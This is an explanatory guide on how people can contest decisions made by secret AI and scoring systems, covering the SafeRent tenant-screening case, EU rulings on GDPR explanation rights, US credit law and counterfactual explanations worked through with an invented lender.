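# Contesting an AI decision when the model stays secret: what outputs can prove and what needs deeper access

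## What it means to contest a decision made by a secret system

Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies use AI systems to score people and to accept or refuse them. The affected person usually learns the result and little else. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may know hardly more, because it often buys the system from a provider that built it and keeps its code and weights (the numbers set during training) secret. Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to challenge such a decision and get it changed if it is wrong. When the model stays secret, contestability depends on the kind of mistake and on how much of the system anyone outside the provider can examine.

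In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher (a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent), applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. More than two months later the management company emailed her that a "third party service" had denied her tenancy. She had needed a score of at least 443, according to a news account in the AI Incident Database. The company gave no further explanation and no way to appeal. The score came from SafeRent Solutions, which screens tenants for landlords. Louis later led a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position) alleging that the score discriminated by race and income. In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of more than $2.2 million in which SafeRent admitted no fault, Fortune (2024) reported. SafeRent's product was a scoring formula, not a large language model, but a newer system would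 leave a similar gap between what the company knows and what the applicant knows.

### What each party could see

Louis saw an email and a number, and was in much the same position as the rejected job applicants described in Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026). They typically cannot find out whether anyone read their application, which variables the system used, which version of it ran, or why they fell below the threshold.

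The management company saw her score and a recommendation to accept or decline. According to the plaintiffs, it did not see the credit details behind the score and could not change the formula, though it did choose the cut-off. SafeRent had the formula, the data sources and the scores of every other applicant.

An auditor sees only what someone agrees or is required to show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes auditors inside the company, outside auditors hired by the company, and third parties such as regulators and journalists, who are independent of the company and usually start with no access.

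A court can order SafeRent to produce material it holds, but only after the claimant has shown why that material matters. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found that claimants in the lawsuits they reviewed could not justify a request for access without facts that only access would have given them. Many of those cases settled or were dismissed before trial.

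### The steps of a contest

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an ideal contest in six steps. The affected person learns of the decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is worthwhile, and then argues for a change. The other side replies with a justification, and somebody rules. Louis got no explanation beyond the score (some laws now require deployers to give one). By her account, she argued anyway, offering references from two landlords and a record of paying rent on time for 16 years. The management company answered that it took no appeals and could not override the screening, and nobody with the power to rule heard her until she sued.

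Diakopoulos distinguishes the explanation of a decision from its justification, and challenging each takes a different argument. If a bank refuses a loan, the explanation might be that the applicant's debt is too high relative to income, while the justification is that lending above that ratio breaks the bank's responsible-lending policy. The applicant can challenge the explanation with facts, such as evidence that the bank has the wrong income on file, and better data would settle that dispute. Better data would not settle a challenge to the justification, which has to rest on norms, such as a fair-lending rule that overrides the bank's policy.

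Real contests are longer and messier. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 of them through court papers, official statements and press reports. Their sample leans towards disputes that drew public attention. The organisations being challenged denied responsibility, played down the harm, blamed their own staff or cited secrecy. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and made no hiring decisions, but the court disagreed. In Idaho, officials claimed that the formula behind disabled people's Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully carried it out fourteen years after the dispute began.

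### Eight kinds of error

"The system got it wrong" can mean at least eight things, and they require different evidence. The examples here are hypothetical versions of Louis's refusal, though the unlawful factor and the invalid prediction resemble what her lawsuit alleged.

| Error | What it means | How it might look in Louis's case |
|---|---|---|
| Input error | The decision used wrong or missing facts about the person | Her credit file contains a debt that belongs to another Mary Louis. |
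| Inconsistency | The same case, or cases alike in every relevant respect, get different results | The same unchanged file scores 430 in the morning and 450 in the afternoon. |
| Unlawful factor | The result depends, directly or through a stand-in, on a characteristic the law forbids using | The formula penalises a type of debt that closely tracks race. |
| Invalid prediction | The score does not measure or predict what the deployer says it does | The score tracks unpaid store cards, which have little bearing on whether a tenant with a voucher pays the rent. |
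| Hidden rule | Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs and that ordinary tests miss | Any file listing one particular former address scores below 443, whatever else is in it. |
| Version error | The system that decided is not the one that was described or tested | Experts validated the 2020 formula, and a revised one scored her in 2021. |
| Procedural error | A required step, such as human review, did not take place | The landlord's policy promises that a manager reads every refusal, and no manager read hers. |
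| Wrong standard | The rule itself is unlawful or unjust, even if applied without mistake | The landlord deliberately applies a cut-off that ignores the voucher covering most of her rent. |

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Submitting a CV twice was enough to reveal this inconsistency. As an example of an unlawful factor, Masaar cites iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government lawsuit. According to the government, the software had built-in age limits and rejected every woman aged 55 or over and every man aged 60 or over.

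Procedural errors differ from other errors because the proof may lie entirely outside the model. In a case against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients alleged that an algorithm had in effect overruled their doctors. Cen and colleagues recount that claims for breach of contract went forward because the company's policies promised that physicians would make the decisions. Records of who signed what, and when, can settle such a question without anyone inspecting the software.

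### The ladder of access

What an outsider can prove depends on their access to the system. The kinds of access below are listed roughly in order of how much the provider reveals.

1. One's own result. Louis had this and little more.
2. Other people's results. A lawsuit can widen the evidence from one refusal to many: the court's *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) covered voucher holders across Massachusetts who had lost housing because of their SafeRent score.
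3. Freely chosen queries. A tester invents applicants, changes one detail at a time and watches what happens. Judging a system from its inputs and results alone is output-only testing, also called black-box testing.
4. Scores as well as decisions. A move from 380 to 440 is visible in the score and invisible in the decision, since both mean refusal at a cut-off of 443.
5. Structured access. Approved outsiders see more than ordinary users do, such as documents or a model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), under controlled conditions.
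6. A secure enclave. The model runs in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter, and the enclave issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran.
7. Escrow. A neutral third party holds a copy of the model and its records, for release or inspection on agreed terms.
8. Full disclosure. The other side, or the public, gets the weights, code and training data.

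The order is only approximate. An enclave and an escrow mostly change who runs or holds the model, and a challenger might learn less from either than from a good set of internal documents. Cen and colleagues argue that access has seven dimensions: the model, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. One can often substitute for another. For example, detailed documentation and the means to run systematic tests may make up for restricted access to the model. The last three dimensions are easy to overlook. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours on the work before an incident on one machine erased the programs and search results stored there.

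Researchers differ on the minimum access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur want auditors to be able to submit queries of their choice, partly because nobody can dispute that the answers came from the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough. The two positions overlap, since Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Courts have sometimes accepted much less access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentencing court's use of a secret risk score because the defendant could check his own score and the facts fed into it, and because earlier studies had found the tool reasonably accurate.

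### Why providers keep models secret

Courts hear trade secrecy more often than any other reason for keeping a model secret. It is a strong reason to withhold the weights and code from a rival, but a weak reason to refuse to tell Louis her own score and the facts behind it. As a reason to restrict queries, its strength falls in between. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that outsiders may be able to reconstruct a model from its answers, which is a reason to cap the number of queries rather than ban them. Most of the commercial objection also disappears if an expert examines the model in an enclave or in escrow and takes no copy away.

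Judges have still often accepted the objection in full. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to interpret DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Such refusals may leave flaws hidden. After a court ordered the release of the source code for FST, a similar program, an audit found that the program left out certain weakly informative stretches of DNA. Nobody could have spotted this choice from the documentation, and it later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

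Sharing a model's weights or internals outside its owner's control creates a serious security risk, while sharing only its results creates almost none. The risk also increases with the range of other things the model can do. Theft of a tenant-scoring formula mainly hurts its owner, but a thief could use a stolen general-purpose model for many other purposes.

Providers also worry that applicants will game the system. Huang and Grote take this worry seriously and add that better-off people are usually better placed to do it. The risk of gaming is a reason not to publish the formula or let applicants query it without limit. It is a weak reason to refuse access to an auditor or a court's expert who is bound by a duty of confidence. It also matters little where applicants can raise their scores only by paying off their debts.

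Protecting other people's data is also a good reason to withhold raw logs and training records, but it doesn't justify withholding a person's own file. OpenAI raised privacy concerns when the *Times* asked for its users' outputs, and by June 2025 the court had ordered the company to keep those logs, including chats that users had deleted. Removing names, or having a neutral expert do the counting, would often address this concern while weakening the evidence only modestly.

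### One wrong decision and a faulty system

Under the settlement of Louis's lawsuit, SafeRent may not issue "approve" or "decline" recommendations about voucher holders from its scoring model for at least five years unless civil rights experts have validated the model for fairness, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The settlement did not decide whether refusing Louis had been a mistake. Her co-plaintiff, Monica Douglas, says a landlord turned her down over her score but relented after a housing group helped her appeal, although the formula stayed the same.

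The two outcomes need different proof. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of US public defenders who face AI evidence, draws a similar point from earlier research, that challenging an output, a decision based on it or a whole system requires different information in each case. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalize the individual case in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. In simplified notation, let x be the true facts about an applicant, p(x) the real probability that someone with those facts pays the rent, and t the probability threshold that reflects how much risk the landlord will accept. By the landlord's own standard, the right decision is to accept when p(x) > t. But the landlord has only the recorded facts, x′, and the model's estimate, q, and so accepts when q(x′) > t. A refusal is wrong by the landlord's standard when p(x) is above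 t but q(x′) is not.

To overturn her refusal on this ground, Louis would have to show that the model is wrong about her. Showing that it errs on a very similar applicant is not enough, because it may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on an individual case: a recorded fact is false and correcting it changes the result; other models with equally good support disagree about this person; or the model ignored something that overrides its prediction. Douglas used the third kind in her appeal, explaining that a past eviction on her record had happened because the landlord wanted the unit for a relative, and pointing to more than 26 years of good history with another landlord. This scheme judges decisions by the decider's own aims, so it cannot be used to challenge the standard itself. Even an accurate prediction can also rest on an unlawful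 factor.

Proof about how a system treats many people may not settle whether it was right about any one of them. Suppose an audit found that one in ten of a screening company's refusals was mistaken. That might be damning for the company, but if nothing else were known about a refused applicant, the odds would still be nine to one that the refusal was right. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform equally well across groups and still discriminate against a particular person, and that one such case does not establish discrimination against the group.

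Their distinction between two standards of evidence helps to connect the levels. Reversing a decision takes more evidence than triggering a review. A one-in-ten error rate seems enough to justify reviewing every refusal, but reversing any one of them depends on that applicant's own facts. Institutions tend to prefer correcting individual cases to examining the whole system. In Arkansas, where an algorithm set the hours of home care that Medicaid would pay for, Pi and colleagues found that officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a system-wide audit. The state gave up the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

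## Getting the record: what an affected person can demand by law

Anyone who wants a refusal reversed on their own facts first has to find out which facts the decider used. In the European Union, people can do this mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In the United States, the oldest rights come from credit law, and newer ones come from state laws on privacy and AI. These laws give the affected person access to personal data, some account of the reasons and, in many cases, a human reviewer, but not access to the model. This is often enough to show an input or procedural error.

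### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 15 lets people ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not it has made an automated decision about them. The organisation must also state why it uses the data, who has received it and the source of any data that did not come from the person. It normally has a month to answer, and the first copy is free.

Asking where data came from can be useful on its own. According to *Oberster Gerichtshof*, a notice from the privacy campaign group noyb, Austria's Supreme Court found that the credit agency CRIF breached the GDPR's limits on reusing data for a new purpose when it collected data from address publishers.

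Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human being, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide that information without being asked.

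The word "solely" in Article 22 used to leave a gap. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, largely closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The administrative court in Wiesbaden had asked how Article 22 applies to scores that predict whether a loan applicant will pay, according to Angela Maria Noguera's note on the ruling. The CJEU held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which knows the formula. If Mary Louis had applied for a flat in Vienna, SafeRent could not have avoided that duty just by saying that the landlord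 made the decision.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, finding that CK could not understand from this information how the score had come about.

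That ruling became final, but the company gave CK no new information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over.

The information that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna judges saw clear signs that the company's account was untrue.

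They appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK needed:

- the personal data about her that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because scoring systems rarely use raw facts. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* classes this item as disclosure of "feature engineering", the step that turns facts into the model's inputs. If a formula gave everyone aged 25 to 34 the same points, for example, a two-year error in a date of birth might leave the score unchanged or move the person into another band. With all the listed items, CK could have recalculated her score.

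A correct recalculation would have proved only that the company's formula and figures were consistent, not that the company had actually used that formula. The expert therefore proposed that Dun & Bradstreet also disclose a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's. Checking the rule against other people's scores would make it much harder for the company to present an explanation written for CK alone as the real one. Because the list would contain other people's data, the Vienna court asked whether the company could disguise their identities or show the list only to a judge or regulator.

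### What the Court decided

The CJEU recognised a genuine right to an explanation of both how the system works and how it reached the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Complexity does not excuse the company from this duty, so a bank that decides with a frontier model cannot answer that nobody understands the model. The Court did not address what a company should do if it has no reliable account of its own system.

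The Court disagreed with the expert about formulas. It said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cited official guidelines that do not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm. This reasoning stops companies from overwhelming people with equations, but an applicant's expert may need the formula to check an explanation, even when the formula is useless as an explanation itself.

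For credit scoring, the Court suggested a simpler explanation, in which Dun & Bradstreet would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Vienna judges could find this form of counterfactual explanation sufficient. She might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have changed the result.

Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the affected person may see. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's data. The person may receive all of the material, part of it or, presumably, very little, though the Court repeated that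 protecting trade secrets or other people's data should not lead to a refusal of all information.

This takes the decision about secrecy away from the party that benefits from it. It also addresses much of the concern about leaks, because staff of data protection authorities are legally bound to confidentiality during and after their employment. But CK could not argue about a document she had never seen. In trade secret lawsuits, EU law lets courts restrict access to secret material, but they must still admit at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Vienna court had pointed to this rule, but the CJEU did not adopt it for explanations. It left the authority or judge to decide how much access to give, and they may need an expert to make sense of the material, as the Vienna judges did.

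### No right to check the explanation

The Vienna court asked whether the information must be complete enough for the person to check its accuracy. It warned that otherwise any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. The CJEU merged this question with two others and answered it only in part. Nothing from paragraph 58 to the end of the judgment gives the affected person a right to verify the explanation.

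Paragraph 63, which comes closest in its wording, confirms only that people may check whether the personal data about them are correct, a right that comes from the general part of Article 15. CK could use that right to find a wrong address, but not to find out whether the address had counted for as much as the company said.

The Court then addressed the contradictory scores. It said that if Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it prepared for the phone operator, CK could demand that profile and an explanation of why it differed from the result the company had shown her. This helps someone who already knows that two accounts conflict, but it gives people no new way to discover that a company's consistent account is false.

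The procedure for trade secrets does not fill the gap either. An authority or court receives the protected material to decide how much of it the person may see. The judgment does not require that body to test whether the explanation is true, though it may well do so. The duty is to explain the procedure "actually applied", so an untrue explanation breaches the GDPR, and Article 58 lets a data protection authority obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. The law therefore allows verification, but the affected person depends on an official who has the time and skill to carry it out.

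*Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary from Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who contest AI decisions. It credits the Court with requiring explanations that people can understand, but objects that the ruling excludes in-depth technical information and creates a burdensome balancing procedure. This criticism is strongest when the dispute is about the model and matters less for input errors, because a person who finds someone else's debt in their file can object to it without knowing the formula.

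### How courts have applied the ruling

CK's case went back to Vienna. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reported that, in another person's case, the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ordered a credit agency on 28 May 2025 to explain its scoring within four weeks. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to have no specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent very good scores to companies in 2016 and 2018.

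The agency claimed trade secrecy but never specified which information was secret, and it failed to submit the material despite the court's repeated requests. The judges rejected the claim. Here the balancing procedure helped the complainant, because a company that will not show its secret even to a judge can lose the protection it claims. But the order came almost six and a half years after the complaint was filed in December 2018, and few people refused a phone or a flat can wait that long.

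In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ordered more than an explanation. It barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and sending scores about one complainant for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consents, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. An energy supplier had rejected the complainant based solely on an algorithmic credit check, PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reported.

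Claimants have had more trouble proving that a score harmed them. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned an order for an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up the complainant's score in April 2019 and could have used it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice, but the lower court had not established that the company did so. The judges held that the possibility of such a decision was not enough, because the right to an explanation concerns a score behind a concrete decision.

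Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires a concrete decision but makes it easier to prove. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains the court's ruling of 21 October 2026 on the claim of a man to whom SCHUFA had sent a table of his scores. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries by the same bank, and SCHUFA gave no reason for the spread.

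The judges recognised that an applicant can hardly see how a bank makes its decisions, so the applicant only has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract soon followed. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and the agency has to cast doubt on that. A bank's legal duty to make its own credit assessment does not defeat the presumption, because the duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. The dated refusal and the record of who received the score are therefore worth keeping.

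Where the right applies, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its ratings and how it weighs different kinds of data. It must also address obvious discrepancies, such as sharply different scores. But the court set aside the order against SCHUFA and sent the case back, because the lower court had not established that the scores affected the man. Pfitzer also reports that the GDPR gives no right to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound, including whether low scores predict anything.

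### Uber and the missing human

Like the claims against UnitedHealth, the Dutch case against Uber concerned a procedural error. Uber was fined €824,990,000, the second-largest fine in the GDPR's history, and the case depended on whether people or software had decided to cut drivers off from their work. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints by 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

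Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch privacy authority found that these decisions were fully automated, which the GDPR prohibits, and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations. It has appealed against the fine, so the findings are not final. Uber told reporters that its policies now include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*).

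Neither finding depends on how the fraud detection worked or how often it was right. Access logs, work instructions and staff rosters can show whether a person examined a case before the account was closed, but not whether the suspicion of fraud was justified.

The harder cases will involve companies that have a person approve whatever the software recommends. Official guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The time the reviewer spent on each case and the share of recommendations they overturned, both found in the deployer's records, are good evidence of whether the review met that standard.

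### Other rights in December 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets an affected person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions that rely on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The decision need not be solely automated, so Article 86 covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

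It is uncertain whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a later amendment postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so a claimant can argue that it already applies. A deployer can reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules on classification take effect. Even if the claimant is right, nobody yet has a duty under those rules to keep the logs and technical documentation that would make a good explanation possible. For now it seems wiser to rely on the GDPR and cite Article 86 as a second ground.

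**Consumer credit in the EU.** Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. When a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. "Involves" is much easier to satisfy than "solely", because these rights still apply when a loan officer signs off on the decision. The directive does not cover ordinary contracts for continuing services, so CK would probably still have needed the GDPR.

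**The United Kingdom.** Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22 in February 2026. They allow most significant decisions to be solely automated, meaning made without meaningful human involvement, with tighter restrictions where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In most cases, people in Britain can therefore no longer object that software should not have made the decision at all. The organisation must still tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

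From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will bind businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions. The rules cover areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain the technology's logic and how it used the output to decide about them. People can sometimes opt out, though a business can often avoid offering this by letting them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of their answers, and the rules exempt much of the data that federal credit and banking laws already cover.

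In 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect. The new law is due to apply from January 2027 and centres on notice, reasons for an adverse result, correction of wrong data and human review. How much an applicant will learn depends heavily on the attorney general's rulemaking.

The rights under US federal credit law are older and in one respect better, because they apply whether or not a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days, that gives the specific principal reasons or offers to supply them. The lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason even if the applicant does not know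 what length would have been enough.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds the right to dispute information in a consumer reporting agency's file. When a refusal relies on a report from such an agency, whoever made the decision must name the agency, and the person has 60 days to request a free copy of their file. If they dispute an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete what it cannot verify. The Act covers tenant screening and background checks for employers as well as credit, so a renter in Louis's position could get a false entry removed. However, the agency need not include its own risk scores in the file, and federal law gives her no general right to have a human reconsider the refusal.

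### What to ask for

Precise requests work better than general ones. The German court found two phrases in the order against SCHUFA too vague, one about the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and one about how much the score meant. The items below therefore name particular records. None of them is likely to expose a hidden rule, because one person's file shows such a rule only if that person triggered it and the explanation discloses it.

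| Ask for | Error it can reveal | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece of personal data behind the decision, with its source | Input error | Strong under Article 15 of the GDPR and, for agency files, under US credit law |
| Each score sent to the decider, with its date and recipient, and the reason for any large differences | Inconsistency | Good in the EU; the German presumption also makes these records useful for linking a score to a refusal |
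| The main criteria, their relative weight and the changes in the data that would have altered the result | Unlawful factor, if it appears openly; a stand-in for race or sex may not | Good in the EU for automated decisions; US lenders owe only the principal reasons |
| Whether a person reviewed the case, when, what they saw and whether they could change the result | Procedural error | EU and UK law give rights to human intervention, but not clearly to the reviewer's records |
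| The system's name and version on the date of the decision, and a promise to preserve both the system and the logs | Version error | Weak; the best argument is the EU duty to explain the procedure actually applied |
| The cut-off and the written policy that turned the score into a refusal | Wrong standard | Arguably part of an EU explanation; a lender may disclose it voluntarily |
| Studies showing that the score predicts what the deployer says it predicts | Invalid prediction | The German court found no such right in the GDPR; a regulator or court may still demand them |
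| If a language model took part, the text it received about the person and the answer it gave | Input error, and sometimes an unlawful factor | Article 15 should cover the personal data in both; the deployer may claim secrecy for its standing instructions |

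## Testing one decision from its own record

An affected person who has obtained the record can start testing the decision without seeing the model. They can check the recorded facts against documents, look for contradictions in the provider's statements, change one fact to see whether the result changes, compare the case with a very similar one, and check whether the stated reason predicts the result. The first two tests require only paperwork, but for the other three somebody has to run the system on altered facts or supply its results for other people.

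An invented lender shows how the tests work. It scores applicants with a simple formula and approves loans at 500 or above:

score = 400 + 2 × income in thousands + 30 × years at current address

Nadia, an invented applicant, has a recorded income of 35 and 0 recorded years at her address. She scores 470 and is refused. She has actually lived there for two years, so her score should be 530.

### Checking the facts and the lender's statements

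Nadia begins by comparing each recorded fact with her payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreement. Freiesleben and colleagues list typical errors: an outdated employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records about someone else with the same name. Applicants usually know only the facts they entered, so the facts the lender collected elsewhere need the most careful checking.

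Correcting a false entry doesn't always change the decision. If Nadia earned 38 thousand and the lender had recorded 35 thousand, correcting that alone would raise her score to 476, and she would still be refused. She has to show that the correction changes the result. With a known formula she could check this in a minute, but with a secret model she needs someone to run it again. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let a person submit a limited number of relevant inputs and see the model's outputs. They argue that the GDPR may already support this, though the CJEU did not go that far in CK's case. Without such access, Nadia would risk committing fraud if she tested the model by sending the lender new applications with false facts.

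If correcting the facts reverses the result, the lender could defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. This makes a proven input error the strongest evidence that one person is likely to find.

Nadia can also compare the refusal with everything else the lender or its scoring company has told her, as CK did with a very good score and a refusal over €10 a month. If two statements conflict, at least one is false, out of date or about something else. Companies may calculate separate scores for separate products, so she should first check that both statements concern the same product, date and data. If they do and still conflict, she has good reason to demand an explanation, but not proof that the refusal was wrong, because the favourable statement may be the mistaken one.

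### Changing one fact

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions without describing how the model works. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the result. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

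In symbols, let x be the recorded facts, x′ an altered version of them, f the model, y′ the result the person wanted, and d(x, x′) the distance between the two versions. The counterfactual is the x′ that makes d(x, x′) as small as possible while f(x′) = y′. A computer can search for it by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalizes missing the desired result, and the second penalizes moving away from the real file. The program keeps raising λ, the weight on the first part, until the altered file's result is close enough to the target. Nadia's target is 500, and there are two ways to reach it by changing a single fact.

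| Version of Nadia's file | Income (thousands) | Years at address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 35 | 0 | 470 | Refused |
| Higher income | 50 | 0 | 500 | Approved |
| One more year | 35 | 1 | 500 | Approved |
| True facts | 35 | 2 | 530 | Approved |

Both counterfactuals are accurate, but only the one about her address points to the mistake. The one a program reports depends on how it measures distance, since £15,000 and one year have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the fact's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median). If the spread is £10,000 for income and three years for addresses, the income change counts as 1.5 and the address change as 0.33, so the program reports the address change, which is smaller. In a district full of recent arrivals, the spreads might be £20,000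 and half a year. The same changes would count as 0.75 and 2, and the program would report that Nadia needed a higher income.

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, partly as a guide for checking their data. The counterfactuals serve that purpose only if the lender includes the relevant fact. If the lender mentions only income, its explanation is true, but Nadia will probably look for better-paid work rather than for her tenancy agreement. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) warn in *Conceptualising Contestability* that a company could in theory shape an explanation to discourage a challenge. The law does little to prevent this. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) write in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* that current techniques permit several plausible accounts of the same model, and that the rules don't make clear how to verify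 them. Nadia should therefore ask, for each recorded fact, what value would have changed the result.

Counterfactuals can sometimes expose an unlawful factor too. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, they then looked for changes to these inputs that would have produced an average predicted grade. For the two Black students, the counterfactual raised the exam score and changed their race to white. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, even though the same network made all five predictions. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that race affected the prediction, but race may also have affected the prediction when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

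The search can also produce profiles that no real person could have. With a cruder measure of distance, it gave one of these students a grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, on a scale that normally ends at about 4.

### Why an accurate explanation may not reveal an error

Suppose Nadia really had moved in last week. Both counterfactuals would still be true, and the refusal would be correct by the lender's own rule. A counterfactual describes how the model responds to the facts it is given, but it does not show whether those facts or the model's prediction are accurate. Wachter and colleagues make the same point with the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A counterfactual would accurately report that belief even though the belief is nonsense.

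Freiesleben and colleagues therefore separate contestability from recourse, which means advice on how to get a better result next time, such as by paying off a debt. Recourse starts from the assumption that the refusal was right, whereas somebody contesting a decision needs evidence that it was wrong. Lyons and colleagues doubt that a counterfactual would usually be enough to contest a decision in court.

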